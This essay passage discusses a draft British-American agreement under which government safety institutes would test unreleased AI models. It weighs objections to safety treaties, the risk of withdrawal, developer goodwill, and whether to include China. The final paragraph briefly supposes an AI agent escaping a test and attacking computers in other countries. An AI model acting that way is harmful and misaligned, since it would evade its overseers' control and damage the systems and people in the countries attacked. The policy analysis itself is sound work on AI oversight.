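In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) argue that the United States should not accept binding constraints on its AI industry. They see the country's lead in AI as a strategic asset and expect rivals to use any American restraint to catch up. They add that countries cannot agree on what "safe" AI means, and that authoritarian states would stay out of an agreement or cheat. Checking compliance would require deep access to models, data and code, which they think governments and companies are very unlikely to grant.

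Much of this argument concerns treaties that limit what companies may build. The draft sets no such limits, and a bad test result would not stop a release. It also doesn't require a shared definition of safety, because each government would judge the results for itself. The prediction about access has proved partly right. American developers have let AISI test unreleased models, but the US government restricted that access twice in 2026.

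McBride and Thierer also warn that countries break their commitments when they feel threatened. This warning applies to the draft, which a president could abandon at will. Chavez points out that Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI on his first day back in office. The draft's notice period would help only if the government respected it. Still, an open withdrawal would do diplomatic damage that a private request to two companies does not. Congress could make withdrawal more diplomatically damaging by writing AISI's authorization into law.

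But legislation takes time, as the British CLOUD Act agreement showed, and AI models change quickly. Britain and the United States could start sooner with a memorandum and an export authorization, and use the annex to keep the tests up to date. The quickest version would also be the easiest to cancel, so AISI would have to accept weak protection at first or wait years for stronger protection.

American officials could fairly ask what they would gain, because CAISI would have no leading British models to test and AISI already gives its findings to American companies without a treaty. A second set of testers can find flaws the first missed, and CEPA notes that national institutes have security information developers lack. Chavez also argues that unpredictable cut-offs encourage allies to replace American technology, in some cases with Chinese systems. But the United States already gets many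 of these benefits from voluntary testing, so Britain would probably have to offer more, such as private tests that CAISI could run itself and experienced staff for joint teams.

A formal procedure could also damage the goodwill that AISI relies on. Developers sometimes give testers more than a treaty would require, and OpenAI once fixed flaws within a day of hearing about them. If the agreement set a minimum level of access, some companies might refuse to go beyond it. The draft should therefore leave voluntary testing in place, as the CLOUD Act agreement left the MLAT in place, and let CAISI approve deeper access whenever a developer offers it.

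Goodwill has become less dependable anyway. Kelly counted two occasions within a month in 2026 when Anthropic did not submit a model to AISI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer take its privileged access for granted. They want it to put more effort into research and into supporting British companies that evaluate AI. That would make AISI less vulnerable to future refusals, but it would not show the government what an unreleased model can do.

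The draft would also exclude most of the world, including China, which has advanced models and a safety institute. Letting a Chinese institute test unreleased American models is politically impossible, and China would probably be just as reluctant to open its own models to foreign testers. Cooperation on incidents is more realistic. The World Internet Conference report recommends cross-border contact points, deadlines for responding to emergencies, and sharing information about near misses. Countries could join such an arrangement without gaining access to anyone's models, and they would have someone to call if an agent escaped from a test and attacked computers on their territory.
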